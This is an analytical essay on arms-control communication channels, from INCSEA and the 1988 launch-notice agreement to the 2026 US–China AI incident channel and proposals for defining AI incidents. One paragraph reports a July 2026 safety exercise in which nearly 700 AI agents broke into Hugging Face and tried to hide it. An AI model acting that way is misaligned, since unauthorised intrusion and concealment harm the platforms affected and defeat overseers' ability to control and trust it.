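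Better evidence comes from Syria, where American and Russian aircraft were operating in the same skies by 2015. INCSEA did not apply over land. That year, with relations still bad over Crimea, the two militaries signed a memorandum on flight safety. According to Russia Matters, it required air crews to keep a safe distance and set up a communications line on the ground, in case radio contact failed, and a working group to deal with problems. The United States also told Russia where American special forces were, so that Russia would not bomb them. In November 2017, officers from the two sides reportedly agreed to treat the Euphrates as a dividing line and to give notice before crossing it.

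So two hostile governments could still negotiate new rules of this type when their forces were close together and neither wanted a clash. One of them was even willing to reveal where its troops were.

### New START stops, and the launch notices continue

The centres faced their hardest test with New START, the treaty signed in 2010 that limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each side could inspect the other's bases, and the two exchanged data and notices about their forces. According to figures in Gottemoeller and Zhukov, these notices made up about two-fifths of the American centre's traffic with all countries in 2022, and nearly four-fifths of the messages it sent.

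The number of notices exchanged under New START did not fall when Russia invaded Ukraine. The American centre received 891 Russian notices under the treaty in 2022, up from 677 the year before, and sent 1,182. The United States also postponed a planned ICBM test as a precaution when Putin announced a "special duty regime" for Russia's nuclear forces at the start of the invasion.

Inspections stopped first, when Russia closed its bases to American inspectors in August 2022. According to TASS's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that flight bans, visa problems and trouble with payments prevented Russian inspectors from working in the United States. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia promised to respect the limits on weapons, but it abandoned the treaty's verification measures and stopped attending its commission.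 A fact sheet by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear dangers, reports that the United States called the suspension unlawful. The United States later withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors in return. Until June 2023 it kept sending notices to Russia, which had stopped sending its own, in the hope that Russia would return to the treaty.

Both governments treated launch notices separately and committed to keep sending them through the centres under the 1988 agreement. The operators continued to test the line several times a day.

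The duty to exchange launch notices did not end with New START, because it also rests on a separate agreement signed in 1988. It is easy to credit the notices to the wrong treaty. On the day New START expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both countries to keep exchanging them, but he described them as a practice under New START (TASS, *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, 2026). In 1988, taking the launch provision out of the START negotiations and signing it separately looked like a way to give a summit something to announce. Because of that decision, Russia could suspend New START, its main arms treaty with the United States, thirty-five years later without suspending the launch notices.

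### Half an hour's warning before Dnipro

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile was capable of carrying a nuclear warhead but did not carry one. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia had sent the United States an automatic warning through the risk reduction centres 30 minutes before the launch. The Pentagon confirmed that it had been notified shortly beforehand.

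Russia gave half an hour's notice, far less than the 24 hours the 1988 agreement requires, but it probably did not owe any. The 1988 agreement covers only ICBMs and SLBMs, and both governments described the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile. The 1971 duty covers launches in the direction of the other party, which does not naturally describe a flight to Dnipro. The 1988 agreement might still have applied, because the Pentagon considered the missile a version of the RS-26, a Russian ICBM, and the agreement does not define an ICBM.

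The negotiators of the 1988 launch notification agreement had little reason to worry about ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, because the INF Treaty was about to eliminate them. That treaty ended in 2019, and the United States and Russia did not extend the launch agreement to cover those missiles.

The 1988 rule was also poorly suited to any wartime launch. The agreement covers "any launch", so on its face it would require a day's notice before an ICBM attack on a third country. Washington would presumably have passed such a notice to Ukraine, which could have used the day to prepare, and no attacker would willingly allow that. Thirty minutes' notice gave Ukraine very little time, but it was long enough for American warning officers to learn that the missile they were about to see was not aimed at them.

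Dnipro could therefore count as a success, since Russia used the channel voluntarily and for its original purpose. But Russia fired a nuclear-capable missile at a city to frighten Ukraine and its supporters, and the warning let it do so with less risk that Washington would misread the launch. A channel that makes accidents less likely may also make this kind of threat less risky to make. Russia might well have fired the missile anyway, in which case it was better for everyone that Russia sent the warning.

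### What still operates in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals for the first time since 1972. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out that this also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with the satellites each side uses to check on the other. At about the same time, the two governments agreed to restore the high-level military communications they had suspended in late 2021, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*.

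A month later Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that the launch notice agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). TASS's *Russia says no intention to dismantle elements of strategic stability with US* quotes him as saying in June that the hotlines were working and that the agreements on missile launches and large strategic exercises remained. He added that the two countries no longer had any regular, structured dialogue on nuclear matters.

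| Duty or channel | Latest public evidence | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Ryabkov said in June 2026 that the hotlines worked | Which lines he meant |
| Reports of nuclear accidents and alarms, 1971 | Russia Matters lists the agreement as in force in January 2020 | Whether either side has sent such a report since 1991 |
| INCSEA | The same list has it in force in January 2020 | Whether the yearly reviews continue |
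| NRRCs | They carry the launch notices, which Ryabkov said were working in March 2026 | How much other traffic is left |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Ryabkov's statements of March and June 2026 | How many notices each side sends |
| New START notices | Russia stopped in February 2023 and the United States in June 2023 | Nothing, since the treaty has expired |

Most of the evidence for 2026 comes from one Russian official, Ryabkov, who has an interest in making his country look responsible. But he spent much of the June interview criticising Washington, and could easily have added a complaint if the Americans had stopped sending launch notices, so he is probably right that the exchange still works.

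Late on November 17 that year, two days before President Trump met Xi Jinping and Putin, the US Air Force fired an unarmed Minuteman III ICBM from Vandenberg in California, a launch that the United States had to announce to Moscow. *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that it had scheduled the test years earlier. The article does not mention a notice to Moscow, but these notices are confidential and routine, so a news report would not normally include them.

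Washington has also tried to spread the practice. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of ICBM, SLBM and space launches. Sputnik's *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026) lists the signatories, which include Norway but neither Russia nor China. The appeal covers space launches, which the 1988 agreement leaves out. It might still not cover a small research rocket like the one that alarmed Moscow in 1995, because such a rocket puts nothing into orbit. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the appeal untenable, according to the headline of RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Moscow can reject the appeal and keep its bilateral agreement, which already requires it to give Washington most of these notices.

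Trump, Xi and Putin's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November created no new obligations. Their declaration promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no date for it, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the result as an agreement to keep discussing the subject.

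### Why some duties survived

Inspections are harder to keep going than messages because inspectors need flights, visas and access to military bases, and a government that is angry with the other side can easily refuse all three. This explains why the inspections stopped first, but it can't fully explain which arrangements lasted, because Russia also stopped sending New START's notices, which were only messages.

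Whom a message protects seems to matter more. Under New START, each side told the other where its missiles and bombers were, so that the other could check the limits. Russia could withhold that information at little immediate risk to itself, and it said it would return to the treaty only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine. A launch notice mainly protects the country launching the missile, which would suffer if the other side mistook a test for an attack. Threatening to stop sending launch notices would therefore be a poor way to put pressure on Washington.

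Meetings also lapsed more readily than communication lines. The working groups, the New START commission and the high-level military contacts all stopped at some point, while operators kept sending test messages. A meeting between delegations looks like normal relations, which a government may want to avoid after an invasion, but operators test the lines out of public view. INCSEA depends on both standing rules and a yearly meeting, so it is the agreement most likely to survive only in part.

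The 1971 duties may have survived because they are too trivial to be worth ending. A government can leave them in force for decades without sending a single report, so we can't infer from their survival whether either side would honour them after a real accident. This explanation is weaker for the launch notices, because each country still tests missiles and has to decide before every test whether to comply.

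### Wars that did not happen

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centres have limited misunderstandings, though they admit this is hard to prove. They cite a 2023 report by the US National Academies, which explains that nuclear risk is hard to measure because nuclear weapons have almost never been used in war and because the danger depends on what a few leaders perceive and intend.

Their best evidence is the contrast between 1995, when a notice was not sent through a centre and a scare followed, and 2001, when a message was sent through one and there was no scare. But the two events differed in much more than the channel used. In 1995 Russian radar crews saw an unexplained rocket in flight, while in 2001 anyone watching television could see why American forces were on alert.

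The surviving record is also more likely to include failures than successes. A misreading that frightens a president has a fair chance of eventually becoming public. If a notice keeps a radar officer calm, the only trace may be a fax in a closed file, and even the officer may not know what he would have done without it. Nobody can count such cases, and there may have been none.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centres exist to prevent accidental escalation and were never meant to stop deliberate threats, so Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine don't prove that risk reduction has failed, as some people believe. This is fair, but by the same reasoning, if the main danger since 2022 has been a deliberate Russian decision to use a nuclear weapon, the centres are probably not the reason it hasn't happened.

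A more modest study could measure how quickly officials translate the centres' messages and pass them to other agencies, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest. The most useful figure would be the time a launch notice takes to reach the officers watching the radar, since the Norwegian notice failed at that step. Moscow and Washington would each have to measure their own half of the process, and neither has an obvious reason to share the result with the other.

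## What the United States and China have agreed, from military phone lines to AI

The United States and China have been trying to prevent accidental clashes since 1998, and in September 2026 they announced an AI channel. Their military arrangements are looser than those between Washington and Moscow. The agreement on safety at sea mostly requires meetings, the rules of conduct for ships and aircraft are voluntary, and Chinese officials did not answer American calls in two crises.

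### A duty to hold meetings

On 19 January 1998 the two defence ministries signed an agreement in Beijing to consult each other about military safety at sea. It entered into force the same day, according to the US treaty series, which lists it as *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998). The agreement is a signed obligation but requires little. Pedrozo, who worked at the Pentagon during the negotiations and later gave legal advice on investigations under the agreement, quotes its purpose as "promoting common understandings" about what each side's naval and air forces are doing. Delegations are supposed to meet once a year, or more often if both sides agree.

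The 1998 agreement copied INCSEA's yearly meeting but not its rules of conduct. An American officer at an INCSEA review in Moscow could name the rule a Soviet captain had broken. American and Chinese delegates had no bilateral rule to cite, so they could easily drift into arguing about whether American forces should be near China at all.

By Pedrozo's account, Chinese delegations used the meetings to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan and American military activity in China's exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and gives China rights over fish and minerals. Pedrozo regards the protests as bad faith. A Chinese delegate could fairly reply that American surveillance flights were causing the incidents, so the flights were an obvious subject for a meeting about safety.

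In August 2022 China cancelled the meetings after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024. In 1980 the Pentagon had decided against skipping an INCSEA review, partly because doing so might have breached the agreement. China cancelled its meetings despite a similar duty to hold them.

### Calls without an answer

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to set up a direct phone line, which opened the following year. In February 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up their own. Both lines carry voice calls, which American officials had rejected for the link to Moscow because they feared hasty words. In 2015 the two militaries added formal rules for using a crisis line, according to Marine Link.

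On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador in Beijing and a retired admiral, spent hours phoning Chinese officials, but nobody would take his calls. The two countries' leaders already had a direct telephone line, but there was none between the defence ministries. The officials may not yet have known what had happened, or may have been unable to speak until their superiors had agreed on a position.

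In the second case, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Lloyd Austin, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and lack of information can't explain the refusal. A Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, said a few days later that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The Pentagon regretted the refusal but did not call it a breach of any agreement.

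American officials see a crisis line as most useful when relations are worst, but Tan treated a call as something the other side had to earn by behaving well. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, objected more broadly at a conference in Singapore that June, saying that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to keep away from China.

Li's argument makes sense from Beijing's position. The United States flies far more surveillance off China's coast than China does off America's, so making close encounters safer mainly helps the United States continue those flights. Beijing may prefer that American crews feel some risk. The Soviet Union had less reason to think this way by 1970, because its own fleet and merchant ships operated all over the world. But Chinese crews run much the same risk in these encounters as American ones, and a Chinese fighter pilot died in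 one in 2001.

The refusal ended in April 2024, when Austin spoke to the next Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun. But a phone line that isn't used again until tensions ease isn't much help in a crisis.

### The case for a US–China INCSEA

Several American officers and academics thought the US and Chinese navies needed an incidents-at-sea agreement (INCSEA) like the one between the Soviet and American navies. In 2007 Admiral Timothy Keating, who was about to take over the US Pacific Command, indicated to senators that Washington should negotiate one with Beijing. Eric McVadon, the retired admiral who supplied the figures on Soviet incidents, and Sam Bateman, a retired Australian admiral, called for one after an incident in March 2009. The academics Mark Valencia and John Van Dyke also favoured the idea.

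The 2009 incident involved the USNS *Impeccable*, an American ship towing underwater listening equipment in China's EEZ. Three Chinese government vessels and two cargo ships approached it. The cargo ships tried to snag its cable and then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Two months later, Chinese fishing boats came within 90 feet of a similar ship, the USNS *Victorious*, whose crew turned a water hose on them. Supporters of an agreement argued that it would make such encounters less dangerous and improve relations between the two militaries.

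Pedrozo opposed the idea in 2012 for several reasons, some of which are weaker now. He argued that an agreement would elevate a navy that was not America's equal, since the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none. China has since commissioned three carriers and now has more warships than the United States. He also thought that a Cold War instrument would define the relationship as hostile. That argument was stronger when both governments still talked of partnership.

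His point about who does the harassing was valid at the time. Between 2005 and 2009, most of the harassment came from the ships and aircraft of two civilian agencies, one for fisheries and one for the ocean, that did not report to the defence ministry. An agreement that covered only the two navies would have missed them. Since then, Beijing has merged most of these fleets into a coast guard and, in 2018, put it under military command, so an agreement between governments could now cover it by name. Fishing boats and cargo ships that act for the state would still be a problem.

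Pedrozo's argument about the law of the sea is harder to answer. INCSEA set rules for how crews should behave when they met, on the assumption that both sides had a right to be there. China regards American surveillance in its EEZ as a hostile act that breaks the "peaceful purposes" rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States maintains that the convention lets any country's forces operate there without permission. If Pedrozo is right about Chinese aims, many of the encounters resemble the deliberate bumping in the Black Sea in 1988 more than the accidents INCSEA was good at preventing. Rules for avoiding collisions would then do little good, because the captains involved would have orders to drive the other ship away.

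Pedrozo also worried about what the United States would concede in the talks. He expected Beijing to ask for fixed distances, as Moscow had, and doubted that American negotiators would refuse again. He cited two examples of recent American caution, including the decision to keep an aircraft carrier out of the Yellow Sea in 2010 after China objected. Two examples are weak evidence for predicting how the negotiators would respond.

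Finally, Pedrozo thought the rules already existed. Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, made the same point in 2011 when a reporter asked about an INCSEA: "We have one. It is called the rules of the road." Roughead meant the international regulations for preventing collisions. Those regulations don't cover a crew aiming its guns at another ship as a threat, so Pedrozo relied on a regional naval code to cover simulated attacks. He argued that China had not followed the existing rules and would probably ignore new ones.

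### The memoranda of 2014

The two governments ended up with something close to what Pedrozo wanted, a text built from existing rules. In April 2014 navies from around the Pacific met in the Chinese port of Qingdao and adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea. It includes coloured flares for different situations and a list of English phrases. gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* quotes a draft that describes the code as "not legally binding", and a Chinese vice admiral, Xu Hongmeng, stressed that it was voluntary.

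That August a Chinese fighter intercepted an American P-8 patrol aircraft over the South China Sea, which Washington called dangerous and unprofessional. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the incident gave American officials a reason to want results before President Barack Obama met Xi Jinping in November. Two working groups held five week-long meetings over eight weeks. The defence ministers, Chuck Hagel and Chang Wanquan, then signed two memoranda of understanding, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*.

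One memorandum sets rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. The other is about giving notice of major military activities, and initially covered announcements of defence policy and observers at exercises.

These memoranda are the nearest US–China example of an understanding between leaders that was later put in writing. Xi had suggested such measures to Obama in June 2013, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) opens by honouring their discussion. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) describes the memorandum as non-binding. Its wording is consistent with that, since it calls the two ministries "the Sides", while the 1998 agreement calls them "the Parties", the usual word in a treaty. A memorandum of understanding can still be binding, as the 1963 Hotline memorandum was.

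A supplement on encounters between aircraft followed in September 2015. Pilots are to follow its rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". This condition badly weakens the supplement, because a pilot ordered to drive off a surveillance plane can claim that flying safely was incompatible with his mission. INCSEA left much to a captain's judgement, but it made no exception for dangerous orders. Under the supplement, crews should also avoid uncivil language and unfriendly gestures.

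In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), Zhou Bo, an honorary fellow of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, called the memorandum the first confidence-building measure the two militaries had managed to conclude. He apparently did not count the 1998 agreement. He also valued the memorandum because it put the Chinese military on a more equal level with a much stronger one. Soviet admirals had liked INCSEA for the same reason, and Pedrozo had opposed a Chinese version partly to deny Beijing that status.

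The Diplomat's *The US China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) correctly predicted that some incidents would continue because the memorandum did not address the underlying dispute. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. This is the American count, and Beijing blames the American flights. Even so, there is little sign that the memorandum had restrained Chinese pilots by then.

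### A missile notice that nobody owed

On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, its first such test over the ocean in more than four decades. Beijing told Washington beforehand, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice as a step in the right direction. Japan said it had received no notice from the Chinese military.

No agreement required China to notify the United States of its 2024 missile launch. China and Russia do have an agreement, signed in 2009 and extended in 2020, to tell each other about certain launches. Beijing therefore accepts such a duty in principle, but it has not accepted one towards Washington, and it did not sign the August 2026 appeal for 24 hours' notice of launches. When notice is voluntary, China can choose each time whom to tell and how early. The 2024 notice was still useful because it gave American warning officers an explanation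 for the missile, and it could serve as a precedent for a rule if Beijing wanted one.

### AI talks before 2026

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping held the first high-level American and Chinese talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

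Delegations met in Switzerland the following spring, and four people who attended told the newspaper that the meeting went badly. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The suspicion has some basis, since Washington was restricting China's access to chips while asking to discuss the risks of AI.

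In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' summaries of the meeting affirm this. The agreement covers only that decision, so it is narrower than the *Los Angeles Times* description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. It doesn't mention the software that might sort radar signals, estimate whether an attack is under way or recommend a response. The 1979 alarm at NORAD started in that part of the system, and a president who has only minutes to decide depends on all of it.

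The Lima sentence is a political understanding, but both governments published it, so each can quote the other's text. It gave neither government a way to check the other's compliance. It was also easy to agree to, because no leader wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan still valued it as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest.

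### How the subject came back

By May 2026 the administration had changed its mind. The *Los Angeles Times* attributes this to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with an unusual ability to break into computer systems. Before Trump's visit to Beijing that month, a senior official said the White House wanted a channel for AI, though its form and formality were "yet to be determined". During the visit the two leaders agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

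The two governments assigned the subject to their trade negotiators. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written before the governments had settled who would take part, called this practical because the trade teams already met often. It also predicted that the talks would lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

The trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng set up the AI dialogue at these meetings and held its first session. The White House also wrote of the "next" exchange, which supports the Chinese account, although some reports call the November talks the first.

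Trade negotiators can keep a subject under discussion, since neither government wants to walk out of tariff talks. But they are not technical specialists like those who helped make the useful US–Soviet texts precise. One side might also use the AI channel to bargain for chips or lower tariffs.

### Two texts from one summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, the Institute for Security and Technology published *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which said the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement". The White House issued its account of the results a few hours later, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the passages on AI from both accounts.

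| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

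The texts match closely enough that the officials must have worked from common wording, and both governments have publicly committed themselves to a channel. But each government published its own version, and neither is a signed agreement. Both versions describe an agreement to create a channel, so they don't show that the channel existed in September.

The obvious difference is in what each side calls the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he signed an executive order that replaced it with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House. He claimed that Xi seemed to like the new term. The White House also stated in its summit fact sheet that the leaders had agreed to use it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects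 the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept using its own term.

This is probably harmless for now, because the executive order changes the American name for the whole field. But it could cause trouble in a binding text. Outside the administration, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, so a lawyer could argue that a duty to report faults did not cover an ordinary model.

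The Chinese word for "incident" is also open to interpretation. The Chinese wording, which China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) repeats, uses *shijian*, a word for any event or incident, rather than *shigu*, the narrower word for an accident. Like the English word, *shijian* seems to let the channel carry messages about deliberate attacks as well as malfunctions.

The same article shows how Chinese state media explained the arrangement at home. It lists handling sudden dangers and reducing misjudgement among the aims of the dialogue, but devotes more space to joint research and the harm done by technological and trade barriers. American officials talk about the channel mainly as protection against an emergency, so each government may be hoping for something the other has not agreed to discuss.

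Neither leader sounded eager for new obligations. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. A few days later, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone, but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

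### What Bessent added on 10 November

Bessent gave more detail on the plan in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, eight days before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his prepared remarks. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

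Bessent's description goes further than the September texts in two ways. He spoke of serious incidents, which implies a threshold, while the texts mention incidents of any kind. He also spoke of alerts, which implies that a government with a problem would tell the other about it. The texts provide only for a communication channel, so a line that both sides could use but never did would satisfy them. Chinese officials may have agreed to the stronger version in private, but Bessent's speech alone is not proof that they did.

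Bessent had earlier named two possible subjects for the dialogue, uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. On the first, either country might have to admit a failure of its own. The second is a danger from third parties, which the US–Soviet agreements barely covered.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Such a commitment would be much wider than the Lima sentence, which covers only nuclear weapons. But according to VOA, the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

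The missing text matters because Bessent described the understanding in more than one way in the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and a little later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

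These rules are very different. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first but probably not the second. A general who approves an offensive and then lets software choose each target would comply with the second but arguably not the first. Bessent was speaking live on television, so it would be unfair to treat his words as treaty language. But without a text, nobody outside the meeting can tell which rule the leaders accepted, or whether Xi would describe it either way.

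Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Soviet and American negotiators, by contrast, could base their rules on real collisions and test launches.

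On 20 November, Trump also told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ, he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. A few days earlier, at the Asia-Pacific summit, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are consistent if he wants limits that he and Xi set themselves, with no international body involved, but that is a guess.

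| Commitment | Where it appears | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both governments' summaries of the Lima meeting | A published political understanding |
| Regular talks on AI, September 2026 | Separate White House and Chinese texts | A published political understanding, with a first session already held |
| A channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | The same two texts | A published promise to create one |
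| Alerts about serious incidents | Bessent's speech of 10 November | One official's description of the channel |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | The same speech | One official's expectation |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview of 20 November | One official's account, in more than one version |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks of 20 November | One leader's statement, with no content yet |

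None of these is a signed obligation. Two of the three published items only set up ways to talk, and outsiders can't check the third.

Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Reuters report on Bessent's interview, as carried by AsiaOne, mentions tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting but does not mention the incident channel.

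### What nobody has defined

The two governments have not published a definition of an AI incident, and American experts suggest different ones. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group proposes a trigger based on what the system does, such as an autonomous agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would cover unexpected behaviour during research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

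During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Triolo's trigger would cover this incident, but Chan's probably would not, because the break-in closed no hospital and caused no comparable damage that anyone has reported. Beijing might still have wanted to know about it, since the same agents could have broken into a Chinese company.

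The threshold is equally unsettled. Bessent used the word "serious" but did not say who would judge what qualifies. Triolo points out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report their incidents, because otherwise it might not know that it had anything to share. The US Navy did not need such rules to learn of its own ships' collisions.

It is also unclear who would answer the line. A Treasury Secretary and a vice premier lead the dialogue, and they can't be on duty around the clock. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, which would need a separate channel to them.

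The September texts also don't require either country to respond. This may be the most important omission, given what happened in 2001 and 2023. A Chinese official who receives an American alert about a runaway agent could decide that the atmosphere is wrong for a conversation, and an American official could do the same after a Chinese cyberattack. Triolo thinks the channel could still be useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

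Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He may be right about agreements to limit the technology itself. A rule about who answers the phone would not set either side back in AI, but Beijing has been reluctant to accept even that in military matters.

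## What a duty to report AI incidents would have to specify

In the accounts they published in September 2026, Washington and Beijing promise a channel for AI incidents but don't commit to using it. A duty to report would also have to specify what triggers a report, what threshold an event must meet, who judges whether it does, when the report is due, what it must contain and what happens if a government fails to report. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

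### What people have proposed

The oldest of these proposals concerns military machines. In a 2021 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on INCSEA. A charity later gave CNAS $100,000 to explore whether such an agreement was feasible. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant at the resulting workshop guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all previous years.

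INCSEA leaves a gap for uncrewed aircraft. A Russian fighter once dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it, which War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* says would have violated INCSEA if the drone had carried a crew. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) still recommends the agreement as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. He thinks it could build on the US–China talks about safety at sea. Such an agreement would not cover a company's software breaking into a foreign website, the kind of incident that has since put the subject on the agenda.

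Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, of the research group IAPS, addressed that kind of incident in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They want a voluntary, dedicated line for urgent technical facts, run by civilian agencies and kept in practice through routine messages. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would write shared definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model the body on the 1998 US–China agreement on safety at sea.

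In a more modest proposal, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating an arms-control-style deal. This may be all that Washington will accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But Beijing would not learn from such an exchange what an American system was doing on a Chinese server at the time. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal notification of a particular incident. Governments can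 share safety knowledge for years without notifying each other of any incident.

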